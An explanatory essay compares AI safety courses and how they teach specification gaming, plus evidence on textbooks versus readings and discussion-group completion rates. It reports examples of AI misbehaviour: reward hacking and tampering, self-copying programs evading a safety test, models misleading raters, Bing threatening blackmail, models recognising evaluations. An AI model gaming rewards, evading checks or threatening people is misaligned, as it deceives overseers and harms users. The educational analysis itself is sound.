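Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in the interest form and about 70 took the course. Applicants had to reproduce an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other situations too. People studying alone can use the same assignment to check whether they are ready.

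The schedule for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists 13 weekly classes. The early ones cover how companies train language models, how attackers get around their safeguards, and how companies decide what models should and shouldn't do. Later classes cover AI that speeds up AI research, deceptive models, economic effects, interpretability, emotional dependence on chatbots, and military uses. Regulation doesn't have its own class and appears under emotional dependence.

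For most classes, a group of students was supposed to run a small experiment and present it. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak was pleased with how this was going. Rinberg agreed it was a very good idea but thought the groups needed more guidance and some credit for their work.

The course's main assignments give students more practice in checking published research than any other course here. For the midterm, students reproduced one of five papers with a small change, such as using a different model. Final projects could go further. One group in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) tested Anthropic's claim that models can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal activity. The students got a smaller open model to do this 20% of the time, but the result depended heavily on how they worded the prompt.

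Barak also works for OpenAI, which he disclosed to students, and eight of the ten guest lecturers on the 2025 schedule worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One commenter on Rinberg's account worried that such a course would dismiss the dangers of building AI that improves itself. One class was devoted to that subject, but this doesn't show whether company employees will question their employers' plans. Some students wanted more time to challenge the speakers.

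CS 2881 is running again in autumn 2026, with some different guests. The academic economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones taught the class on economics, which OpenAI's chief economist had taught the year before. By early October, Barak (2026) had posted students' notes on the first six lectures, some with video. This makes the course one of the most up-to-date options for someone with the right background.

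People who follow the Harvard course at home miss much of what its students had. Each project group met a teaching assistant, and Barak reimbursed up to about $500 of costs for each final project, though most groups spent much less. Students rated the course 4.43 out of 5 on average in the official evaluation, against 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025), but they had the whole course and had competed to get in. The videos come from a fixed camera that can miss the whiteboard and parts of the discussion. A few students thought recording nearly every class had made people less willing to speak openly.

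## How does the same lesson differ from course to course?

Nearly all introductions to AI safety teach that a system can score well on the target its developers set and still fail to do what they wanted. Suppose a video site trains a recommender to get as many clicks as possible, and the recommender can promote one of three videos. The numbers are invented. "Benefit" is how much each viewer thinks, a month later, that the video helped (positive) or harmed (negative) them.

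| Video | Clicks per 1,000 users | Benefit per viewer | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 50 | +2 | +100 |
| Comedy sketch | 80 | +1 | +80 |
| Miracle cure | 150 | −1 | −150 |

Clicks are a reasonable target because people often click on things they like, but the recommender will promote the miracle cure, the worst of the three videos for viewers. Picking videos at random would do slightly more good than harm, with an average total of +10, so viewers end up worse off as the recommender gets better at winning clicks.

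The CAIS textbook, the Atlas, MAIA's discussion course and Google DeepMind's short course all cover this problem, but they spend very different amounts of time on it and describe it in different words.

| Course | Space or time for the lesson | Main term | Background expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS textbook | About 14 pages, in chapters 1 and 3 | Proxy gaming | None |
| AI Safety Atlas | A chapter of about an hour | Specification gaming | Some technical background |
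| MAIA | One weekly meeting | Outer alignment | None, but machine learning experience encouraged |
| Google DeepMind | A 10-minute talk and a short quiz | Specification gaming | None stated |

### Different words for the problem

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the real goal, as clicks stand in for benefit. Hendrycks calls exploiting the gap between the two "proxy gaming" and applies the term to people as well as machines. In the recorded talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks mentions that earlier speakers had called this reward hacking.

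Grey and colleagues use "reward hacking" more narrowly. In the Atlas, specification gaming is the general problem, and reward hacking is the form in which a system finds an unintended way to earn its reward. In another form, reward tampering, the system interferes with the reward mechanism itself. The recommender hacks its reward when it promotes the miracle cure. It would tamper with its reward if it edited the site's records to add clicks that never happened. The site might stop the hacking by rewarding viewers' later judgements instead of clicks, but a system that can edit the records could fake those judgements too.

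MAIA's term, outer alignment, describes what developers are trying to achieve, not how the system misbehaves. *Week 2* explains it as getting AI to pursue what people care about rather than an imperfect substitute. *Week 3* covers inner alignment, or whether a model has learned the goal its developers trained it on.

Google DeepMind's course makes nearly the same distinction but calls the two failures specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not. Suppose the video site correctly rewards benefit, but every video in its training library with an excited title happens to be good. The recommender may learn to promote excited titles and keep doing so when someone uploads the miracle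 cure video. Viewers get the same bad recommendation as before, but changing the reward won't help because it was already correct.

A 2025 Anthropic post on MAIA's reading list suggests that the two failures can overlap. It describes how a model that learns to cheat for rewards can go on to misbehave more broadly. MAIA requires the post for the week on inner alignment and recommends the technical paper a week earlier, under outer alignment. Krakovna's quiz has no category for cases where a faulty reward teaches a system a bad goal, which it then pursues even where the reward is correct.

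Hendrycks treats most of this as a robustness problem and uses "alignment" mainly for deception and power-seeking. The idea is that a proxy has to hold up when a system optimises hard against it. Someone who reads the CAIS book and then joins MAIA's course may not realise at first that they have already studied outer alignment.

### Rat tails, boats and Lego

Hendrycks starts with an example about people. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for every rat's tail, and residents began cutting off the tails and letting the rats live. The next examples involve software. A health system's algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to judge how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm picked out fewer than half of the Black patients it should have. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game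 that gave points for hitting targets. The agent found a place where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it scored more than it would have by following the course, even though it kept crashing and catching fire.

Students need no mathematics to follow these stories, and the healthcare case shows that a bad proxy can hurt people without any advanced AI. But the comparison with people has a weakness, because the residents of Hanoi knew what the officials wanted and chose to cheat them, while nothing in the boat agent's training indicated that anyone cared about finishing the race.

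The Atlas chapter is more technical. It explains what a reward function is and why a measure tends to become less reliable once a system optimises it (Goodhart's law, which Hendrycks also covers). The Atlas introduces the idea earlier, in its chapter on risks. In the edition hosted by CeSIA, one example is a group of self-copying computer programs that researchers tested in an isolated environment. The programs evolved to recognise the test and passed it by not copying themselves there, then copied themselves faster outside. This is more worrying than the boat example because the programs defeated a safety check.

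MAIA concentrates on language models. One of the four required readings is OpenAI's 2022 account of training models to follow instructions, and two others are about models that mislead people. The fourth is a 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind on specification gaming in simpler systems. According to *Week 2: Goals and Misalignment*, a reader's notes on the article, an unexpected shortcut can also be a good new solution. MAIA's participants therefore have to consider whether a surprising result fails the real goal, as well as whether the designers expected it. MAIA requires no background, but a newcomer may find research papers on language models harder to follow than Hendrycks's example about rats.

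Krakovna also wrote the quiz in Google DeepMind's course, so the two courses are not independent sources on this subject. In one of the cases set by Shah and Krakovna, the designers want an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They reward it for getting the bottom face of the red block above a certain height, and it flips the block over instead. In another case, an agent playing the game Qbert lures an enemy off a cliff, earns enough points for an extra life, and repeats this forever. Both look like specification gaming, because the agents are competent and the rewards are wrong. A third case, in which GPT-3 fails to repeat a strange piece of text, looks like incompetence.

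The DeepMind examples are mostly from games and laboratories, which keeps the cause of each failure clear. In an everyday example from Google DeepMind (2025), an assistant asked to book cinema tickets hacks the booking system to get seats that are already taken.

### What developers can do about it

Hendrycks thinks choosing a better target can help but will never be enough. A simple proxy leaves out things people value. A complex system may split its goal among parts whose aims then conflict. Whoever judges the results may have too little time or information, or make mistakes. Hendrycks therefore recommends continually checking the proxy against the real goal and adjusting it. The video site could compare clicks with viewers' later judgements every month, but the miracle cure would have been on the front page for a month by the first check.

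Companies may increasingly use AI to evaluate other AI systems, because people are too slow. These evaluators are proxies too, and the system being tested may learn to fool them. Hendrycks says it isn't known whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, but attackers have had it in past research on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model). More AI evaluators may still miss the subtler attacks.

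Grey and colleagues explain the training methods in more detail and divide them into two groups. Imitation methods train a system on what people do. In behavioural cloning, the system copies people's actions, while in inverse reinforcement learning it tries to infer the goal behind them. Feedback methods train a system on people's judgements. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the main system to score well with that model. Constitutional AI replaces some of the human judgements with an AI's, based on written principles.

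Feedback still fails if the judges can't tell good from bad. Suppose the video site asks viewers to rate each video right after watching it. Viewers of the miracle cure video haven't yet discovered that the cure doesn't work, so they each give the video +2. Its total is now 300, against 100 for the cooking lesson, so the site still promotes it, even after paying to collect ratings.

In a single meeting, MAIA participants read OpenAI's article on training models with human feedback and a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues on how this kind of training can teach models to mislead people. They get less explanation of the alternatives than Atlas readers do, but they are unlikely to leave thinking that human feedback is a complete solution.

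Google DeepMind's short course spends 28 minutes on the alignment problem and 27 on the company's own technical approach, according to its outline. The main idea is amplified oversight, which Google DeepMind describes as being able to tell whether an AI's answers are good. The course sums up the principle as "knowing what the AI system knows". For example, a video recommender might have data showing that people who watched a video about a miracle cure soon searched for a doctor, and a rater who could see that data would be harder to fool.

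Robust training, interpretability, safer design and stress tests get four or five minutes each, which is enough to learn what each is for but not to judge how well it works.

### What students have to do

The *Robustness* page on the CAIS website has three review questions, in which readers explain how inaccurate proxies can cause harm, give an example of Goodhart's law, and explain why it might be risky to have AI systems evaluate each other. Readers can click to see a model answer of about a sentence for each. The questions quickly check memory and don't require readers to apply the idea to a new case. The model answer about Hanoi also goes further than the book by stating that the rat population grew, whereas Hendrycks writes only that residents may have spared the rats to secure more tails. The question page for the section that introduces proxy gaming, *Rogue AIs*, has no question about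 it.

The Atlas chapter teaches through reading, and groups add their own discussion. *Week 6: Specification*, a session plan whose number and title match the chapter's, has participants bring their notes and put statements or questions in a shared document. MAIA expects that by the end of its meeting, participants should be able to evaluate how much methods such as RLHF help and what they leave unsolved, as well as describe the problem.

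Google DeepMind's exercises demand the most from a student working alone, because the student has to diagnose unfamiliar failures and invent one. Shah and Krakovna suggest a recommender that plans ahead to get clicks or likes. To complete that exercise with the video site, a student would need to add a subgoal the recommender might learn, such as hiding health warnings because viewers who see them stop clicking on miracle cures. The course outline allows three minutes for each exercise, which is very little unless that time covers only the recorded instructions.

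### When developers race each other

The video site's managers might find out that the miracle cure harms people and promote it anyway. If they switched to the comedy sketch, clicks would fall from 150 to 80 per 1,000 users, and a rival that kept the cure could take their advertisers. None of the training methods in the Atlas would solve this problem, which no longer comes from a mistake in the target.

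The CAIS book covers AI races in the most depth. About 14 pages of its first chapter are on the subject, and the chapter on collective action builds on them, although some of that chapter is about other kinds of conflict. It uses payoff tables to explain why two developers might both rush, and then has about 15 pages on why rivals fail to strike a bargain that would suit both. For example, neither can be sure the other will keep its promises, and each may have information the other lacks.

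Hendrycks also connects racing with the difficulty of controlling a single system. In February 2023, Microsoft gave selected users access to its Bing chatbot. When a philosophy professor disagreed with the chatbot, it replied, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you." Hendrycks blames Microsoft for putting speed before safety. A student who had taken only a technical course might look for the fault in the model's training and not ask why Microsoft released the chatbot so soon.

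Grey and colleagues cover competition only briefly, as one of their risk amplifiers. Readers learn that it matters but don't work through why sensible companies get stuck in it. The governance chapter has more about possible responses, such as controls on computing power and international agreements.

MAIA covers the subject in two separate weeks. *Week 4* includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the CAIS paper on which the textbook's first chapter is based, so the two courses share some material on racing. The paper is one of five required readings and is very long for a course that assigns no work outside its meetings, so many participants probably read only part of it.

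MAIA's *Week 7* then approaches competition through law and policy. Participants assess how well US chip export controls have worked and how they have helped the United States keep its lead over China. This task is more concrete than filling in a payoff table, but it covers the race mostly from the US perspective. A policy that keeps one country ahead may give it time to be careful, or it may push the other to hurry. Readings on verifying international agreements, and on whether China takes AI safety seriously, are recommended but not required.

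None of the talks Google DeepMind lists has racing in its title. The 18 minutes on governance cover what a company can do internally, such as testing its models for dangerous abilities. Speakers may mention competitors in passing, but a viewer could easily conclude that a developer with good methods and procedures will use them.

The two lessons therefore leave students with different blind spots. Readers of the CAIS book will easily see why an organisation keeps a harmful target, but they may not be able to tell whether a particular failure came from the reward or from what the model learned. DeepMind's course gives students good practice in making that diagnosis but teaches them least about who profits from leaving the fault alone. The Atlas helps readers match a failure to a training method, but they may easily forget that a company might not want to pay for one. MAIA's participants get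 the clearest view of how current language models game their raters, but they see less of how the same thing happens in hospitals or government offices, where changing the rules might help more than changing the training.

### How much the courses disagree about the danger

The failures used as examples in all four courses were chosen because they are instructive. They show that systems can exploit a bad target, but not how often this happens or how much damage it will do. A course needs a further argument to explain how the kind of failure that sends a boat round in circles could lead to a disaster. Hendrycks argues that more intelligent systems will find more loopholes, and that people will give them more power to act on what they find.

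One objection is that a more intelligent system should also be better at understanding what people really want. Hendrycks answers by separating kinds of empathy. Psychopaths are often good at working out what others think and feel, but this doesn't make them kind, and an AI system could likewise use its understanding of people to deceive them. MAIA's course gives the same answer using the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. Both replies show that a capable system might not care about people, but they don't help much in estimating how likely that is.

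MAIA gives more room to disagreement about speed than about danger. In *Week 1*, participants learn the main arguments that AI progress will accelerate or slow down, and the optional readings include a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether AI might suddenly leap ahead. The week on threats has no such balance. All five required readings explain or argue for the danger, and the learning objectives are to explain the key ideas and connect them to real harm, not to judge how strong they are. Woodside regretted the same gap in the CAIS summer programme of 2022. A facilitator can still raise objections, but participants won't have read a good statement of them.

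The Atlas has a similar emphasis. Grey and colleagues report experts' differing views on when AI might transform society, and discuss several scenarios for how quickly it might improve. But they open their introduction with a long quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, and include no sceptic alongside him. Hinton sees no path that guarantees safety and thinks it might be sensible to stop developing AI.

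Hendrycks names few opponents in the passages on rogue AI, but he does say how sure he is. He calls the section on goal drift the most speculative, and says that power-seeking may arise only in narrower circumstances than people assumed in earlier discussions. These remarks are useful to a careful reader but easy to miss among the vivid accounts of what a rogue system could do.

According to its outline, Google DeepMind's course gives arguments for why planning towards a misaligned goal could be a source of extreme risk. The outline lists no talk on how probable that is. In a June 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety, disagreed with most people in the field, who expect AI systems to acquire goals disastrously unlike people's unless developers work very hard to prevent it. Shah said there was "no particularly compelling argument" that this happens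 by default.

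## Is a textbook better than a set of curated readings?

MAIA and the Atlas both teach how an AI system can pursue the wrong target. MAIA assigns four articles by different groups of researchers, whereas the Atlas explains the ideas in one chapter. BlueDot also relies on existing articles. The Atlas team thought this was a poor way to teach beginners, so it wrote a book. It was probably right about complete beginners, but most of the direct evidence comes from the team itself, and the most relevant experiments used material on the Irish potato famine rather than AI safety.

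### The trouble with links

The team complained in its first Manifund proposal that a student often has to read much more than the page a syllabus links to. Researchers write blog posts for colleagues who have read the earlier ones. A newcomer opens those earlier posts, finds that they depend on others, and may read half a dozen pages to understand one idea, while the syllabus lists the reading time for only the first page.

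The 2021 Cambridge round supports the complaint about time. Based on the hours participants reported, they spent 3.3 hours a week on preparation if the weekly calls lasted as long as scheduled. That is about two-thirds more than the organisers had planned.

Inconsistent vocabulary adds to students' work. Besides the four names for specification gaming, they had to work out how "deceptive alignment" relates to "scheming", and "inner alignment" to "goal misgeneralization". Philosophers, economists and mathematicians may also express the same insight differently. The team says it has seen working researchers taught by such courses waste time in discussions because of these confusions.

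A textbook author can standardise the vocabulary only within that book. Someone who finishes the Atlas and starts reading papers will still meet other terms, but should by then know enough to recognise the ideas behind them.

### Research debt

The team takes its broader argument from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017). Understanding a new idea takes effort, which Olah and Carter call interpretive labor, and the writer can do more of it or leave more to the reader. A writer explains something once, but every reader has to understand it, so small improvements to the explanation add up. Olah's blog posts averaged more than 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save about 28 hours per post.

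Research debt builds up when researchers publish ideas without doing enough of this work. In a group of N researchers who all want to follow each other's work, each person's effort is roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining their own ideas and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. Suppose 100 researchers each spend 20 hours explaining their own work and two hours reading each colleague's, for a total of 218 hours per person. If they spent twice as long explaining and this halved the reading time, each would need only 139 hours. When the reading becomes too much, people specialise and lose track of the rest of the field.

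By this reasoning, the Atlas seems well worth the time it takes to maintain. The team needs at least 20 hours to revise a section, and more than 400 students used the book in six months. A 20-hour revision would make up for the time spent on it if it saved each of those students three minutes.

However, Olah and Carter also say that one person writing a textbook cannot solve the problem, because nobody has the energy to refine every idea from scratch. The Atlas had one full-time worker in early 2025. Ryan Kidd, who gave the project its first grant, wondered whether it should eventually become a wiki, which would spread the work among more people. The calculation also counts every minute saved as a gain, although students may learn something from putting ideas together themselves.

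### Preference is not learning

The team's strongest-sounding evidence, reported in a funding proposal, is that 90% of participants in the ML4Good bootcamps preferred the draft textbook to BlueDot's materials. Segerie had taught at the bootcamps. The proposal does not say how many people answered, what they were asked, or whether they had read both sets of materials.

The sample size affects how much this result shows. If 9 of 10 participants chose the textbook, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar participants who would choose it runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If 90 of 100 did, the interval is 82% to 95%. Participants may also have wanted to be kind about a book that one of their teachers was writing.

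The team also reports that students who could choose between AISF's list of links and a single organised text overwhelmingly picked the text, without prompting. This is somewhat better evidence because it concerns what students did. But they chose before doing the reading, so they may have picked what looked like less work. Their preference is still useful to know, since students learn nothing from articles they don't open, but it doesn't show that those who read the textbook understood or remembered more.

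AIS Collab Germany, which ran discussion groups for newcomers, was more cautious about switching. In a report on its winter 2023 and summer 2024 rounds, the organisers recommended stable, well-curated materials, such as BlueDot's, "until the custom textbook matures". They probably meant the Atlas, which AI Safety Collab was using by early 2025. Their advice was about timing and does not imply that they preferred curated readings in principle. Articles that stay the same may suit a group better than a textbook that changes halfway through the course or has missing chapters.

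Participants in the German programme rated the depth of the material 3.9 out of 5 in the first round and 4 in the second. They spent about 135 and 145 minutes a week preparing, within the two to three hours the organisers had advertised. But only about 18 of 63 active participants answered the first survey and eight of 60 the second, and the organisers describe the report as still in progress. The programme then expanded well beyond Germany. CeSIA counts the 2025 round of 236 participants among the Atlas's users, so the organisers seem to have judged the book ready or nearly ready.

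### Experiments with other subjects

Education researchers have more carefully compared learning from one text with learning from several. Wiley and Voss (1999), in *Constructing Arguments from Multiple Sources*, had students read about the Irish potato famine and then write about it. According to Annenberg Learner (2019), some students read an ordinary textbook chapter, while others read the same text cut into eight pieces, which the researchers presented in random order as separate sources. Some students had to write a narrative and others an argument.

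Students who had separate sources and wrote an argument understood the subject best. Their essays connected causes more closely, and they did better on tests that required them to draw inferences and recognise analogies. An argument needs evidence from several sources, so these students could not just retell one source after another.

However, Wiley (2001) notes in *Supporting Understanding Through Task and Browser Design* that students in the earlier study who did not have to combine the sources learned less from them than from the textbook. A reading list may therefore be worse than a textbook if students only have to read it.

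Wiley's own experiments tested whether seeing two sources side by side helped. Thirty undergraduates read about the famine in one browser window, in two, or in two with instructions on how to use them, and then wrote either an argument or a narrative. Those who wrote arguments did better on all three main measures of understanding. Students who used two windows and wrote an argument clearly did better than those who used one window and wrote a narrative only when they had the instructions. Each condition had only about five students, but arguments also produced better results in a second experiment, in which 40 undergraduates read about earthquakes and volcanoes.

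Wiley also tracked the eye movements of four students. The two preparing a narrative read each document once and said they were ready to write. The two preparing an argument reread sentences that helped explain the causes of the famine. This was only a pilot, but it suggests how the task may have made a difference.

An earlier pilot failed because students who were given two windows immediately dragged one off the screen to make the other bigger. They preferred the simpler arrangement, although Wiley later got the best results by giving students two windows, instructions and an argument to write. This bears on the Atlas team's evidence, because students who choose a single text over a list of links may be making the same mistake.

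These experiments tested separate sources under unusually good conditions. Wiley and Voss chose a small number of short, relevant documents with no links in them, so students never had to look elsewhere for an explanation. Typical AI safety readings have the faults that the Atlas team complains about, so they will probably do less well.

Beginners may also be poorly suited to learning from several sources. The review *Effects of Instructional Conditions on Comprehension from Multiple Sources* (Wiley, Jaeger and Griffin, 2018) explains that readers must keep track of who wrote each text and why, notice where the texts agree or conflict, and build one account from them all. Students seldom do this unless prompted. But *More Than (Single) Text Comprehension?* (Mahlow, Hahnel and colleagues, 2020) notes that there was still little empirical evidence on how much harder it is to understand several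 texts than one.

Prior knowledge seems to matter as well. In one study in the review, undergraduates read several texts about climate change and then wrote either a summary or an argument that included their opinion. Only those who already knew a lot about the subject learned more from writing the argument, while the others did better with a summary. Most people on an introductory AI safety course are closer to the second group.

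There may also be little benefit in assigning a long list. In *What Happens When Students Read Multiple Source Documents in History?*, Stahl, Hynd and colleagues (1996) gave high school students documents about the Gulf of Tonkin incident in the Vietnam War. The students' understanding became more consistent over the first two documents, but not after that. Although they took plenty of notes, they tended to ignore what they had read when they gave their opinions. A third document could still correct a mistake that the first two shared, but the five required readings in MAIA's week on threats may add less than their number suggests.

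Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on an AI safety course, though it would not be difficult. An organiser could randomly assign half the groups a textbook chapter and the other half articles on the same subject, then ask everyone to diagnose unfamiliar failures a month later.

### What the original articles add

Sam Wineburg, a historian of education, objects even to well-written history textbooks. In *Opening Up the Textbook to an Alternative Viewpoint*, he argues that they achieve their harmony "only by squelching discordant notes". Wineburg distrusts the kind of "seamless narrative" that the Atlas team wants to make from scattered papers.

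This worry is fair for AI safety, because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. A textbook can report that Rohin Shah finds the usual argument for misaligned goals unconvincing, but students who hear Shah explain this at length can better judge his reasons. They can also see how confident he is, which summaries often leave out.

Readings by several authors can still be one-sided, though, as MAIA's readings on threats are. A textbook with a good chapter on objections would give students a broader view than those do, so a lot depends on who picks the readings. The Atlas team itself says in its 2025 appeal on Manifund that BlueDot does a great job of choosing the best existing explanations.

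Articles are also better practice for future researchers, who will have to read papers that nobody has summarised. A textbook author has already decided which results matter and which weaknesses to mention. The paper summaries in CAIS's 2022 summer programme let students practise judging this for themselves. Someone who only wants to follow public debates about AI needs this skill less.

Finally, a course designer can replace an article much faster than an author can rewrite a chapter, which helps MAIA revise its course between terms. But the new article may assume something that the old one explained, and nobody may notice the gap until a discussion goes badly.

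### How a 2024 textbook has aged

Hendrycks knew that the details of his book would become outdated, so he built it around "time-tested" ideas from other fields, which he hoped would help readers adapt as AI changed. Three statements in the book show how well this has worked.

Hendrycks writes that AI systems may "in the future" become more aware that they are being evaluated, and this has now happened. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes cases in which the model wrote that it thought it was being tested.

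The explanation around that statement is much less dated and needs only a change of tense. Hendrycks compares such systems to Volkswagen cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. He concludes that people will need better ways to evaluate AI than watching how it behaves, which is more useful advice now than when he wrote it.

A table of AI abilities has aged worse. Hendrycks presents it as one possible way to rank systems, and it puts ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini in the lowest tier of general AI, for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. Skill in mathematics doesn't settle how general a system is, but few people would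 compare that model to an unskilled person. ChatGPT and Gemini have kept their names while the models behind them have become far more capable, so a student could easily take the table as current.

In the third statement, Hendrycks describes OpenAI as a limited partnership owned by a nonprofit, with a cap on what investors can earn. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and dropped the cap. This also affects the book's advice, because Hendrycks suggests that AI companies consider a capped-profit structure, and the best-known company to try one has given it up.

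A teacher could correct all three in a few minutes, but someone reading alone might not know they need correcting. CAIS has since updated the material for its shorter Coursera course. Reading lists age too, and MAIA still requires articles from 2020 and 2022. But articles show their dates, and students expect an old paper to describe old systems. They may not expect this of a textbook that a course still uses.

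### Using both

Hendrycks ends each chapter with recommended reading. The list for the chapter on how AI works includes an introductory video on neural networks for beginners and, for advanced readers, the original paper on the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates a language model's performance to its size and the amount of training data. The chapter explains the law, so readers already have some background when they open the paper.

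The Atlas team also expects people to combine its book with other materials. It describes the Atlas as a "base layer" on which other courses can build, and has suggested the interpretability chapter as preparation for programmes that train researchers in that subject. But busy students may read only the Atlas, much as some groups used Grey's one-page summaries of the AISF readings in place of the originals.

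The experiments suggest how a course could avoid this. For a week on wrong targets, participants might first read the Atlas chapter on specification, which takes about an hour, and then two of the articles MAIA uses: DeepMind's on specification gaming and the paper by Wen and colleagues on models that learn to mislead their human raters. They would then write a page on whether human feedback could have prevented the failures that DeepMind describes. Those with some background could argue for an answer, and complete newcomers could summarise what the two articles imply about it, but everyone would have to use both articles. This would probably take three hours or more. That is too much for a course like MAIA's that sets no work outside its meetings, but it is about what participants in the 2021 Cambridge round spent preparing each week.

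## What does a facilitated discussion group add?

Running a discussion group takes far more work than providing a text for people to read alone. Participants generally say they value the discussions, and groups keep a much larger share of their members than big self-paced courses do. It is unclear how much of that difference the groups cause, because people who apply to join one are probably more motivated from the start.

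### Who does the work

BlueDot recruits and selects participants for its courses, sorts them into groups and pays the facilitators. A local group can instead take a published text and do the rest itself. BlueDot shares its discussion documents, software and facilitator training materials with such groups, but according to its *Running versions of our courses 2026*, it won't host the software for them or train their facilitators.

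A local group can be very simple. Dillan's *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum* advertised two Zoom groups that would each meet for an hour a day over five days, with an application form and a Discord server. Members would cover the same material as BlueDot's participants, but with half the discussion time and an organiser from a non-technical background instead of an expert.

AI Safety Collab, the ENAIS programme, combines the two models. A central team does the administration for many local groups at once.

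| Job | BlueDot | AI Safety Collab | Independent local group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting participants | BlueDot | Local organisers, with templates | The group |
| Applications and scheduling | BlueDot | Central team | The group |
| Finding facilitators | BlueDot | Local organisers, with help from the central team | The group |
| Training facilitators | BlueDot | Central team | The group, with published materials |

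A self-paced course needs none of these jobs except recruiting.

For the winter 2026 round, ENAIS estimated that a local organiser would spend 2 to 10 hours a week on outreach until applications closed on 14 January. After that, the role would take up to three hours a week, depending on whether the organiser also led a group. An organiser who signed up on the last day, 28 December, would therefore have spent roughly 5 to 25 hours finding participants. In summer 2025, AI Safety Collab also asked organisers to talk individually with their most engaged participants after the course. It pooled facilitators, so a local group without enough of its own could still take part.

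The Field Building Blog's *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)* argues for this arrangement. Almost every university group runs an introductory course, and organising it takes up most of the group's time during the semester. If a central team took over the administration, organisers could spend more time learning about the field or running projects that need someone there in person. The blogger runs an organisation that does marketing for such groups, and so has experience of the problem but also a stake in the idea.

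BlueDot had already tried something similar with a few groups. One of its staff replied to the post that involving a third party can create more work than it saves, especially on a small course. Groups wanted their own facilitators, different readings, translations or meetings in person. There was also one more set of people to tell whenever a facilitator fell ill or a room was unavailable.

AI Safety Collab has dealt with this partly by offering less choice. *AI Safety Collab 2025* (Evander H., gergo and ENAIS, 2025) describes a plan to let groups choose between the CAIS curriculum, BlueDot's materials and the Atlas. By the time sign-ups opened, there were two tracks, the Atlas for technical topics and BlueDot for policy. The winter 2026 round used only the Atlas, but AI Safety Collab still offered a Spanish-language cohort that February, with facilitators in Mexico and Spain.

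### Sixty-three per cent of whom?

In early 2025 the organisers advertised a completion rate of 63% "in recent cohorts". AIS Collab Germany's published figures for its first two rounds show where that number came from and how much it depends on who is counted.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 | 201 |
| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 | 123 |
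| Completed | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Completed, as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% | 34% |
| Completed, as a share of attenders | 48% | 63% | 55% |

The advertised rate matches the rate among people who attended in summer 2024, the better of the two rounds. Someone who has just attended a first session might want to know that figure. An organiser deciding how many facilitators to recruit also needs to know what share of applicants turn up, since 55 of the winter applicants never attended.

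The share of applicants who came at least once rose from 53% in the winter round to 72% in the summer round, and a larger share of those who came finished the course. If the no-show rate had stayed the same as in winter, only 34% of summer applicants would have completed the course instead of 46%. So a bit more than half of the improvement came from fewer no-shows, which had nothing to do with what happened in the discussions. The organisers later recommended asking people when they were free before forming the groups, which suggests that awkward meeting times had been part of the problem.

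Participants didn't have to do much to complete either round. In winter, weekly attendance fell from about 90% to about 40% by the eighth week. In summer, it started at 78%, dropped to 38% and recovered to 48% at the end. If those percentages refer to people who had attended at least once, about 25 people came in the last week in winter and 29 in summer. The organisers counted more people than that as completing, so they can't have required everyone to attend the final session. They can't have required a project either, because fewer than five people submitted one in winter and two did in summer. The organisers recommended stricter requirements for certificates, compulsory projects and a final quiz.

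The groups also became very small. In winter, 63 people were split into 12 to 14 groups of about five. At 40% attendance, a typical group would have had two members left besides the moderator, unless the organisers merged some.

BlueDot lost fewer people than the German organisers did. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session, down from 71% in the March round, possibly because BlueDot had added a week to the course. BlueDot may have kept more people than the German organisers because it could choose among its applicants, whereas they accepted 82 of 83 people in summer 2024, or because it paid its facilitators.

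Markov Grey, the Atlas's main author, remembers much worse attendance. In the team's first proposal on Manifund, Grey recalls that half the participants in AISF groups tended to drop out by the fourth week, and that by the end often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 (17% to 30%) still came regularly. This is one person's impression of a handful of groups, some of which universities ran independently, and it comes from a funding request for a book meant to reduce dropout. It may still be accurate for those groups, since an average of 67% across a whole course could include some groups that lost almost everyone.

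### Growth, and a change of course

In spring 2025, AI Safety Collab had 372 applicants, accepted 312 and placed 236 in groups. London had the most participants, with 32, followed by Paris, Berlin, Moscow and Bengaluru. The organisers describe the 2025 round as about five times the size of the summer 2024 round, but 236 is just under four times the 60 who attended in 2024. Even that ratio overstates the growth, because the 236 includes anyone who was placed in a group but never attended. The published report leaves the 2025 attendance and completion figures blank.

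By December 2025, ENAIS was advertising a completion rate of 54% in recent cohorts, without saying which cohorts or whom it counted. The rate may have fallen as the programme grew, or the organisers may have started counting differently. The winter 2026 course was half as long as the earlier ones, so its completion rate will not be comparable with theirs.

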